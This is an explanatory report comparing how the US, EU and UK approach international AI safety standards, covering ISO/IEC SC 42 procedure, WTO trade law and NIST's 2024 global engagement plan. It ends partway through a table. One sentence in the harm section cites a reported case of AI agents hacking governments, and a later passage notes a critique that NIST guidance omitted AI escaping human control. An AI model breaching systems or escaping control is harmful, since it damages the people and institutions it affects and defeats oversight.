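# International cooperation on AI safety standards: the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom compared

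## What AI standards are and why countries try to agree on them

AI standards are published documents that set out common terms, tests or requirements for artificial intelligence. Companies use them to build and check their systems, and governments draw on them when they write rules. International cooperation on AI safety standards aims to make these documents, and the related testing, work in more than one country. The same few companies sell their models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but the three have taken different approaches. The US relies on voluntary standards and testing, while the EU has a binding law, the AI Act. The UK has no general AI law, but a government institute there tests the most capable models by agreement with their makers.

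### Standard, regulation and conformity assessment

A standard is usually defined as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This definition comes from a vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that coordinates government work on standards, adopted the wording in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Consensus requires an open process in which participants have to deal with sustained objections, but it does not require unanimity. A company's own safety policy is therefore not a standard under this definition.

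A regulation is a rule that the law obliges people to follow. An annex to the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty on how member states may use product rules, distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. A standard can still become binding if a law or a contract requires it. Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, whether they come from a regulation or a standard.

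Car crash tests illustrate the difference between a standard, a regulation and conformity assessment. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results, a practice that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes in a comparison with AI. In this example, a standard would be a voluntary document that specifies the speed, the wall and the dummy, so that every laboratory runs the same test. A regulation would be a law against selling any car whose dummy takes more than a set load on the chest. Conformity assessment would be running the test and comparing the result with that limit. Ordinary usage is looser, and the agency's compulsory rules for cars are called "safety standards" even though they are regulations by these definitions.

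One standard relevant to software that ranks job applicants is ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, which covers how to assess how well a machine-learning system sorts cases into classes. The EU AI Act, a regulation, treats hiring software as high-risk and sets strict requirements for it. Checking that the software meets those requirements is called conformity assessment. A vendor could measure its error rate exactly as TS 4213 prescribes and still break the law, because a method for measuring errors does not set a limit on them.

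Unlike hiring software, which has one job, a frontier model can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The term means a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. A UK House of Commons committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this breadth separates frontier AI from conventional tools. It also makes "safe" harder to define, since nobody can list every use in advance. Because the most capable models keep improving, a legal definition of frontier AI needs a threshold that somebody keeps up to date. Under the US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model with alarming abilities in biology but modest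 ones in hacking could fall outside that definition.

### Four kinds of AI standard

Terminology standards fix what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, covers basic AI concepts, but by 2024 NIST was asking for clearer common definitions of generative models, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and model openness. A government can also cause confusion by changing its vocabulary. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", a word that usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A draft testing guide released in November is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven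 Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A foreign regulator who took "SI" in its usual sense would think the guide was about a different kind of machine.

Measurement and test-method standards specify how to test. Examples are TS 4213 and ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks, or roughly how steady their output stays when the input changes. Few such standards exist. NIST counted the projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI in June 2024 and found that only 3 of 28 published documents and 4 of 33 in progress were about measurement. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

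The shortage matters because small choices in how a test is run can greatly change the result. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If one laboratory gives it a single attempt and another gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the second will record a success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a government that compared them without knowing the settings would conclude that they came from different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the US, the EU and the UK, completed its first guidance on such choices in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as covering the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. The guidance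 is advice to outside evaluators, not a formal standard.

Management-system standards set out how an organisation should run its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does this for AI. It covers who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how managers review the results and correct what went wrong. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard.

Performance or safety requirements specify what a system has to achieve. An example is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety, which concerns whether a machine's protective functions work when needed. In June 2024 it was still under development in three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. No title on the committee's list at that date was about limits on a frontier model's capabilities.

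Of these, only a performance or safety requirement could show that a model is safe to deploy, and only when combined with a sound test method that produces a score to compare with the required limit. Even then, the result covers only the danger tested. AI evaluators also face a difficulty that crash testers do not, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to draw it out. The Network's guidance therefore has a part on "capability elicitation".

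A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an organisation follows a process. The audit covers the company's management and not its models, so a company could hold a certificate, follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The certificate has some value, because a developer with no procedure for finding risks will probably miss some, and evidence about process may be all there is for dangers that nobody can yet measure. NIST gave much the same reason for relying on process frameworks, which it said matter most where the metrics for performance standards do not exist. But process frameworks are a substitute for performance standards, so a claim that a developer "meets international AI standards" is hard to assess without knowing which kind it refers to.

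### Reasons to agree across borders

The simplest argument for common standards is that they save money. If three governments each require their own test of the same model, the developer pays for three tests, and three sets of scarce experts do similar work. With common methods, one test could serve several regulators even where their laws differ, which NIST calls regulatory interoperability. Two countries could set different limits, for example, and still accept the same measurement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* makes a similar case and announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. The hope is that institutions in one country will trust evidence from another. OpenAI would save money if they did, which is a reason to examine the criteria closely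 but doesn't make the argument wrong.

Countries also try to agree on AI standards to protect market access. A national rule works as a trade barrier, whatever its purpose, if every foreign firm must redesign its product to comply. Under the WTO treaty, states may protect health and safety but should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, the treaty also strongly encourages them to base their measures on international standards. It is less clear how far the treaty applies to AI, because it covers products, and a model that customers use over the internet is arguably a service.

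Another reason to agree on standards is the fear of a race to the laxest rules. If one country requires a month of testing and its neighbour requires none, developers have a reason to launch in the neighbouring country, and the stricter government has a reason to loosen its rules. Recent European experience gives this fear limited support. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act amid talk of burden reduction and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes more cosmetic than real and thought that Brussels had mainly gained time. Competitive pressure seems to have delayed the high-risk rules more than it weakened them. A voluntary standard cannot stop such a race, because whoever wants laxer terms can ignore it. Only a binding minimum could. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission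 called for a step in that direction, mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The argument from harm is stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about where companies will move. A model tested in one country, or not tested at all, can do damage in another. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions AI agents hacking governments and links to a case involving an OpenAI agent in Australia. Australian law can punish such a breach afterwards, but it has much less control over the testing an American company does beforehand, so Australia has an interest in the quality of that testing.

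### Reasons for caution

Countries want different things from AI, and a common standard can hide their disagreements without settling them. NIST accepted that views on social questions vary between countries and suggested existing human rights agreements as common ground. These differences matter more for some subjects than others. Governments can probably agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. It is harder to agree on how to measure whether a hiring system treats people fairly, because the choice of what to measure depends on what one thinks fairness is.

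A government also gives up some control when its law relies on an international standard, because people outside its own institutions then write part of its rules. Many of them work for the companies concerned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working on a self-regulatory standards body of their own in September 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Secrecy is a stricter limit on agreement. The American tests of cyber capability are classified, so they cannot become an open international standard. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency between evaluators as possible, but makes an exception for sensitive material such as test sets on chemical and biological weapons.

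The strongest objection to standards for frontier models is that the science may not be ready. NIST warned that a standard written too early may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". If a law then requires it, companies bear the cost with little or no gain in safety. In 2024 NIST listed terminology and some test methods among the topics ready for standards. It wanted more research on red-teaming protocols, and it placed conformity assessment further off because there must first be a standard to check against. Later evidence supports the warning. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It proposed developing best practice first and formal standards afterwards.

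A standard can also come too late to be useful if the technology has already moved on, and NIST thought that the ordinary process might well be too slow for AI. It compromised by publishing guidelines and technical reports, which take less time but rest on less consensus. This suggests that countries can start by agreeing on terminology, test settings and what a test report has to disclose, since mistakes there are easy to correct. Limits on what a model may do are riskier to set in a document that takes years to revise.

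### Three starting points

In the United States private organisations write most standards, with federal agencies among many participants. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Joe Biden told NIST to plan how to promote AI standards abroad. Federal testing of frontier models is also voluntary. Under the order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order creates no licensing requirement. The White House finalised the framework for this in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A voluntary accord with industry followed in September, which Robles (2026) covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. NIST's testing arm is the Center for AI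 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. California departs from the voluntary approach with its own frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues, examines the law's implementation.

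The European Union regulates AI through binding product law, much as it does machinery or toys. The AI Act, which will take full effect in 2028, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amendments moved the main deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI still applies from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company that follows the relevant European standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

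The United Kingdom leaves AI to the existing regulators in each field and has added the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which examines frontier models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this lack of statutory power among the gaps in British policy. The UK still usually relies on pledges from companies. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development.

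### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which calls for a plan on global AI standards. |
| November 2023 | The UK sets up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, and NIST publishes its plan for global engagement. |
| November 2024 | Governments found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later takes its present, longer name. |
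| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs the order on voluntary access to frontier models, and the European Parliament adopts the amendments to the AI Act. |
| 22 September 2026 | The Dutch government publishes the call by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing. |
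| 29 September 2026 | The White House presents its voluntary accord with AI companies. |
| December 2026 | News outlets report that leading developers have signed the Dumfries House Principles. |

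## How international standards bodies make AI standards

Four organisations write most of the international standards on AI: ISO, IEC, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They differ most in who can vote.

### Who votes

ISO has one member for each country, its national standards body. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, while China's is a government agency. IEC has the same structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. IEC (2026) reported 23,333 experts and 824 publications for 2025. In both organisations each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts for as much as China's. Companies cannot vote, so a company that wants influence has to join the relevant committee of its national body and persuade its other members.

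ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies and universities can pay to join its standards arm, ITU-T, and they draft much of the text, but only governments can approve a document with consequences for regulation. ITU-T's multimedia committee, Study Group 21, also works on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. A workshop in Geneva in July 2026 built on that work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

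IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Individuals vote on some of its standards, representing themselves rather than a country, while companies and institutions vote on others, with one vote each. In both cases, at least 75% of voters must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the yes-or-no votes must be in favor. IEEE's best-known work on AI concerns ethics in design. IEEE 7000, from 2021, sets out how engineers can find ethical problems while designing a system.

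The work of these bodies overlaps, and they try to keep track of what the others are doing. ISO, IEC and ITU held a joint summit in Seoul in December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) presented it as a way to bring technical work into line with public policy. ISO lists IEEE, ITU, the European Commission and the WTO among the organisations in liaison with its AI committee. Liaison organisations can comment on drafts and propose projects, but they cannot vote.

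### SC 42, the joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC work together on AI through subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of their joint committee on information technology. SC 42 first met in April 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat, and its chair, Wael Diab, is American. Countries can join as participating members, which must vote on the committee's drafts, or as observing members, which follow the work. SC 42 has grown quickly, according to figures from ISO, Diab's *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) and its own *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

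| Date | Participating members | Observing members | Published documents | Projects in progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 | ISO |
| October 2023 | 37 | 23 | 20 | 39 | Diab |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

More than 800 experts contribute to this work, and about 250 attend a typical plenary meeting, half of them remotely. In the year to September 2025, the committee published eight documents, including guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people (ISO/IEC 42005) and on explaining its outputs (ISO/IEC TS 6254). It also added 17 projects, on subjects such as incident reporting, risks in generative AI and testing AI systems. The new subjects in the business plan did not include limits on dangerous capabilities, such as how much help a model may give with biological weapons.

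### From proposal to publication

A standard passes through six stages, with an optional preliminary stage for ideas that are not ready. The joint ISO/IEC Directives set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). The joint committee on information technology also has its own supplement, so details can vary.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another permitted proposer suggests a project | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of participating members voting say yes, and at least five of them supply experts |
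| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes are yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes are no |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two voting conditions as at enquiry |
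| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | None |

The chair has considerable discretion in deciding whether a committee has reached consensus. If an important group keeps up its opposition, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the objection and carry on. The objectors can appeal. The committee must also respond to every comment it receives. Nobody can change the technical content at the approval stage, so the enquiry ballot is the last real chance to alter a standard. A draft that passes enquiry with no technical changes goes straight to publication.

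The ballots and a single round of comments take at least 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), not counting drafting time. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Three years is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a full standard, and a contested one can take longer.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, shows how long a standard can take. ISO was publicising the committee's approach to management systems in November 2021. The draft had reached the enquiry stage by late 2022, and AI Standards Hub (2022) gave British readers until 2 January 2023 to comment. IEC (2023) dates publication of the 51-page standard to 18 December 2023, almost a year after the British deadline. Europe took longer still to adopt it through CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations.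 The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026.

### A ballot with invented numbers

Suppose SC 42 puts a draft to an enquiry vote. Of its 49 participating members, 31 vote yes, 14 vote no and 4 abstain. Fifteen national bodies that are not participating members also vote, 13 yes and 2 no.

Abstentions do not count, which leaves 45 votes from participating members. Of these, 31 (68.9%) are in favour, just above the required two-thirds. The other condition covers all 60 countries that voted. Sixteen of them (26.7%) voted against, which exceeds the 25% limit, so the draft fails despite the participating members' support.

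If two of the participating members that voted no gave no technical reasons, the Directives would exclude their votes too. The yes share among participating members would rise to 31 of 43 (72.1%), the negative share of all votes would fall to 14 of 58 (24.1%), and the same draft would pass. A government that opposes a standard for political reasons therefore needs a technical objection for a no vote to count.

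When a draft fails, the committee can revise it for another vote, return it to the comment stage, turn it into a technical specification (a less authoritative document) or cancel the project. For example, ISO/IEC 29500, which defined Microsoft's format for office documents, failed a fast-track vote in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes negative, Quality Digest reported.

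### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can comply with 42001 without an audit, but many want a certificate to show customers. To certify a company, an auditor looks for evidence that it has the required processes and uses them. According to Aona AI, which sells AI risk services, the main clauses require a company to choose controls for its risks, assess the impact of its systems on individuals and society, and make sure staff are competent. The company also has to keep records, manage its AI suppliers, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

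For example, an auditor at a bank whose chatbot answers customers' questions might ask for the impact assessment and check that a manager with the right authority approved it. The auditor might then follow a few complaints through the files to see whether staff recorded each one, found the cause and changed something. These checks can expose a company that doesn't follow its written procedures, but the auditor could do them all without testing the chatbot.

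Another reason a certificate is weak evidence of a model's behaviour is that the company decides how much risk to accept. If two banks use the same model, and one tolerates a wrong answer in every 100 while the other tolerates one in every 10,000, both could pass the audit by following their own policies consistently. The company also chooses which parts of its work the certificate covers, so a certificate for a customer-service product is no evidence about the same firm's research models. Since auditors usually return once a year, the model may have changed several times between visits.

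The value of a certificate also depends on the quality of the audit. SC 42 did not publish specific requirements for auditors of AI management systems until July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Those requirements, ISO/IEC 42006, should make certificates from different auditors more comparable, but they do not add any test of a model.

### How trade law gives standards weight

ISO cannot require countries to adopt its standards, but the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards some legal force. Under Article 2.4, a government that makes a technical regulation must base it on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the government's legitimate aim. Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation does so and pursues an aim such as safety,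 it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although other governments can try to prove otherwise.

A dispute about tinned fish shows how the duty works. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, which lives mainly in European waters. An international food standard also allowed the name for other species if the label made clear which kind the tin contained. Peru, which exported one of them, complained. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the standard as a basis for its rule. A similar dispute over AI could arise if a country demanded its own robustness test for imported medical software when an ISO/IEC test would suffice.

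For frontier models the duty has much less effect, because it applies only where a relevant standard exists or is nearly complete. SC 42 has no standard on dangerous capabilities, so a government regulating them has no standard it must start from. Even if one existed, the government could argue, perhaps correctly, that a three-year-old method was ineffective against the dangers of current models. It is also unclear, as noted earlier, whether a model that customers use online is a product at all. The agreement binds governments, not companies. Since late 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the members it needs to hear cases, so a government that loses a dispute can stall the ruling by appealing.

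Whether a standard counts as international also depends on who wrote it. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO, IEC and ITU fit that definition, and EU law reserves the term "international standardisation body" for those three. The United States has long argued that any body with a sufficiently open process should qualify, which would help IEEE. The International Network's testing guidance would probably not count, because the network has only ten members. A standards body run by AI companies for themselves would face the same difficulty.

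### Is the process too slow?

Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as calling the usual development cycle for standards "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". The pace of AI development supports his view. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. A standard may take 36 months to go from first proposal to final vote. If that rate held, capacity would grow roughly 35-fold to 500-fold in that time.

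SC 42's plans look slow compared with these figures. Its series on functional safety was already under development in June 2024, but in September 2025 the responsible group still listed publication among its goals for the next 36 months. Another group listed a "potential AGI related topic" as work for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

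Defenders of the process can reply that some parts of a standard go out of date more slowly than the models do. A rule that testers must report the model version, the number of attempts and the tools available will still make sense in 2029, while a fixed list of test questions may be useless before the enquiry ballot closes. Singapore's proposed standard on benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is a good test of this argument. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) stresses methods that make results reproducible and comparable. The committee can also change its priorities faster than it can finish a document. In September 2025, its plan still assigned the number 42119-8 to a different topic, five or more years away.

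*Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Singapore's officials want standard-setting to start earlier. This helps only if somebody already knows how to do the tests. At an event during SC 42's April 2026 meeting, speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NIST and elsewhere discussed work that could come before formal standards, such as joint testing projects. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly proposed settling best practice before formal standards. This seems right for frontier models, because the ISO and IEC process can make a good method official and spread it widely but is poorly suited to inventing one.

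### Do rich companies dominate?

Only countries vote on international standards, so companies have no formal control over them. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, and the group's convenor must set aside any national position. But companies can influence a text long before the vote. Whoever proposes a project also nominates its leader and is supposed to provide a first draft, or at least an outline. Only five countries have to supply experts. An organisation that can pay a few good engineers to write for three years will shape most of the sentences that countries later vote on.

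Taking part is expensive. SC 42 holds two plenaries a year, and recent hosts include Seoul, Versailles, Delhi and Singapore. Attending remotely saves the air fare but still takes time. The business plan does not break down the 800 experts by employer, so it is hard to tell how many work for AI developers. It lists officers by country, which can be a poor guide to who employs them and whose experience went into a standard. For example, the convenor of the working group on trustworthiness appears under Ireland, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) lists him as a senior director at Huawei's Irish research centre. This is not improper, because the rules expect experts to have employers.

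Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are in liaison with SC 42, so they can appoint experts and propose projects. They cannot vote, and they have far less money than a large technology firm. Developing countries have a stronger formal position because they can vote. They made up a third of the committee's members in both October 2023 and September 2025, while total membership grew from 60 to 75. ANSI (2024) has recommended helping low- and middle-income countries to take part. Training courses now exist, but they last only a few days, while a standard takes years to develop.

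The best reply to the objection is that companies know things that a safety standard needs. Few people outside the leading developers have run large evaluations of frontier models, and a standard written without those developers might be impossible to follow. That is a good reason to include them, but it does not explain why their critics should have to pay their own expenses. Public money for independent experts would meet much of the objection without excluding anyone.

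### Do states use standards for advantage?

*我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a news report from November, reports that a Chinese official described the country's role as moving from active participation to leadership. China leads 29 general AI standards projects at ISO and IEC and is promoting 49 more for particular industries. It prepares for this work at home through a national AI standards committee, which held a three-day meeting in December 2025 with more than 400 representatives and 12 working-group meetings (SESEC, 2026).

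These figures are better evidence of effort than of control. Leading a project gives a country influence over the draft, but the draft still needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes. China held one of the 19 officers' posts in SC 42's business plan, while the United States and Ireland held four each. A Chinese-led standard also does not necessarily favour Chinese products. ISO/IEC 5259-4, one of the documents that officials mention with pride, is about data quality, and a Chinese standards official says that EU bodies now use it as a reference for checking compliance. A standard could create a commercial advantage if it required a patented technique, but the Directives require a committee that knows of such a patent to ask its owner to promise to license it worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

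The United States also promotes its interests through standards. A State Department official spoke at ANSI's April 2026 course on AI standards for East Asia and the Pacific (ANSI, *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization*, 2026). Singapore's testing proposal builds on tools its own government had developed. Countries normally bring what they already have and try to persuade the others. Europe may have the most votes to gain from coordination. Ten of the 25 participating members listed for the May plenary of SC 42's parent committee were EU countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). If only those 25 voted on a draft, seven votes against it would be enough to stop it, since that is more than a quarter. The EU's members could therefore block it together, which neither China nor the United States could do alone.

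Concern about state influence is more justified at ITU, where governments are the members and many have few experts. According to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), Chinese firms have helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries then adopted. At ITU's summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool the world's resources for evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. China sent a large delegation of officials and executives. Capelouto noted that Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American AI laboratories stayed away, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. A State Department spokesperson accused China of drawing countries into dependence on "substandard Chinese technical standards". American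 experts who think a Chinese benchmark is poor can propose a better one to Study Group 21, but only if they attend.

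## The American plan of 2023 and 2024: work through allies and existing standards bodies

The Biden administration wanted Americans to take part in standards bodies and to bring allies with them. Section 11 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave three government departments and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) specific tasks involving other countries, most with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023.

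### Section 11, clause by clause

| Clause | Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11(a) | State Department | Expand engagement with allies and lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks | None |
| 11(b)(i) | Commerce Department, with State | Write a plan for global engagement on AI standards | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
| 11(b)(ii) | Commerce Department | Report to the president on priority actions under that plan | 180 days after the plan |
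| 11(c)(i) | State and USAID, with NIST | Publish an AI in Global Development Playbook | 29 October 2024 (365 days) |
| 11(c)(ii) | State and USAID, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Develop a Global AI Research Agenda | 29 October 2024 (365 days) |
| 11(d)(i) | Homeland Security, with State | Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt US safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
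| 11(d)(ii) | Homeland Security | Report to the president on reducing cross-border risks to US infrastructure | 180 days after the infrastructure plan |

Clause (a) required American diplomats to explain US policy to allies and encourage them to support voluntary commitments like those that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. It also required them to develop common principles for regulating AI, which was ambitious because the United States had no general AI law of its own. The clause set no deadline and named no document to produce, so it is hard to say what would have counted as fulfilling it.

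Clause (b) of the order required the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to prepare a joint effort with allies and standards bodies on "AI-related consensus standards" outside military and intelligence work. The order suggested that the plan for this effort cover terminology, data handling, ways to verify that systems are trustworthy, and risk management.

The playbook in clause (c) had to adapt American guidance on AI risk to countries with different economies and institutions, and the research agenda had to cover AI's effects on jobs. State and USAID released both in September 2024. Clause (d) reflected the fact that infrastructure crosses borders. For example, the American and Canadian electricity grids are connected, so a faulty AI system at a Canadian operator could cause trouble in New York.

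Section 11 placed duties only on officials, so it did not oblige any company, American or foreign, to follow a standard. Elsewhere, the order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The national strategy and the Risk Management Framework

The order told Commerce to follow two existing documents. One was the national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, which the White House published in May 2023. The strategy favours voluntary standards that respond to the market. Under it, private bodies lead, while federal agencies do research, coordinate and send experts. TechNet (2024), which lobbies for technology executives, quoted the strategy's statement that strength in standards had been "instrumental to the United States' global technological leadership". That statement is in tension with NIST's point in its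 plan that people around the world will adopt a standard only if they think it favours no particular nation.

The other document was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI instead of listing every danger. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, liked this design because new risks can fit under existing headings.

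The framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that reorders its queue of head scans so that doctors see likely bleeds first. To govern the risk, the hospital decides who answers for the software and who may switch it off. To map the risk, it works out whom the software affects and what could go wrong. To measure the risk, staff run the software on the hospital's past scans and check whether it does worse for some patients or scanners. To manage the risk, they decide whether to use the software and with what safeguards, and keep watching it afterwards.

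If tests show that the software sends a real bleed to the back of the queue once in every 1,000 scans, a hospital doing 20,000 scans a year can expect this to happen to 20 patients. The framework helps the hospital find this figure but sets no limit to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) objected that developers could therefore comply with the framework without reducing any risk. The objection describes the framework correctly, and NIST conceded part of it in the plan, writing that organisations still needed better ways to set and apply their risk tolerances. But a single limit could hardly suit both a hospital and a film-recommendation service. The lack of a limit matters most for frontier models, where one company's error of judgement can hurt people who never dealt with that company.

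In 2024, critics found the framework's draft companion on generative AI either too demanding or incomplete. SIIA counted more than 315 actions that NIST had marked as a minimum, which it considered too many, especially for small firms. The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* objected that the draft's twelve risks did not include AI systems escaping human control.

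NIST connects the framework to foreign documents through crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one document to the parts of another. NIST (2024) listed one with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework among its achievements for November 2023, and SIIA cited another with Japan's guidelines for business. A company that has done the work for one country can use a crosswalk to see how much of it counts towards another's expectations. But linking every pair among ten national frameworks would take 45 crosswalks, and each would need updating whenever either document changed. NIST preferred international standards largely for this reason, but accepted that crosswalks were quicker to make.

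### What NIST proposed

NIST published the plan, numbered NIST AI 100-5, on the day it was due. It set four aims:

1. Standards should rest on sound science, and people should be able to get and use them.
2. They should reflect the needs of people in many countries and professions.
3. Standards bodies should write them through an open process that seeks consensus.
4. Working on them should strengthen relations between countries.

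NIST also wanted standards to be performance-based where possible, which means that they set a result to achieve and leave the method open.

Many of the recommended actions were ordinary administrative work. The plan called for agencies to give staff time to sit on committees and count it towards their performance, for the National Science Foundation to direct research money to the priority topics, and for the State Department and NIST to translate key documents. It also recommended that Americans run a "roadshow" at AI conferences, because many researchers there know the technology well but know little about how standards are made. NIST advised preferring international standards to national or regional ones in negotiations and urging other governments to do the same.

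The plan named a lead agency for each government action but set no budget, deadline or measure of success. NIST addressed its main recommendations to everyone in the United States with an interest in standards, most of whom it could not instruct.

### Ready and unready topics

NIST ranked possible topics by four criteria: whether people agree that a standard is needed, whether foreign participation would improve it, whether early delivery matters, and whether the science exists. It applied them by judgement, without scores.

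| NIST's assessment | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; incident response |
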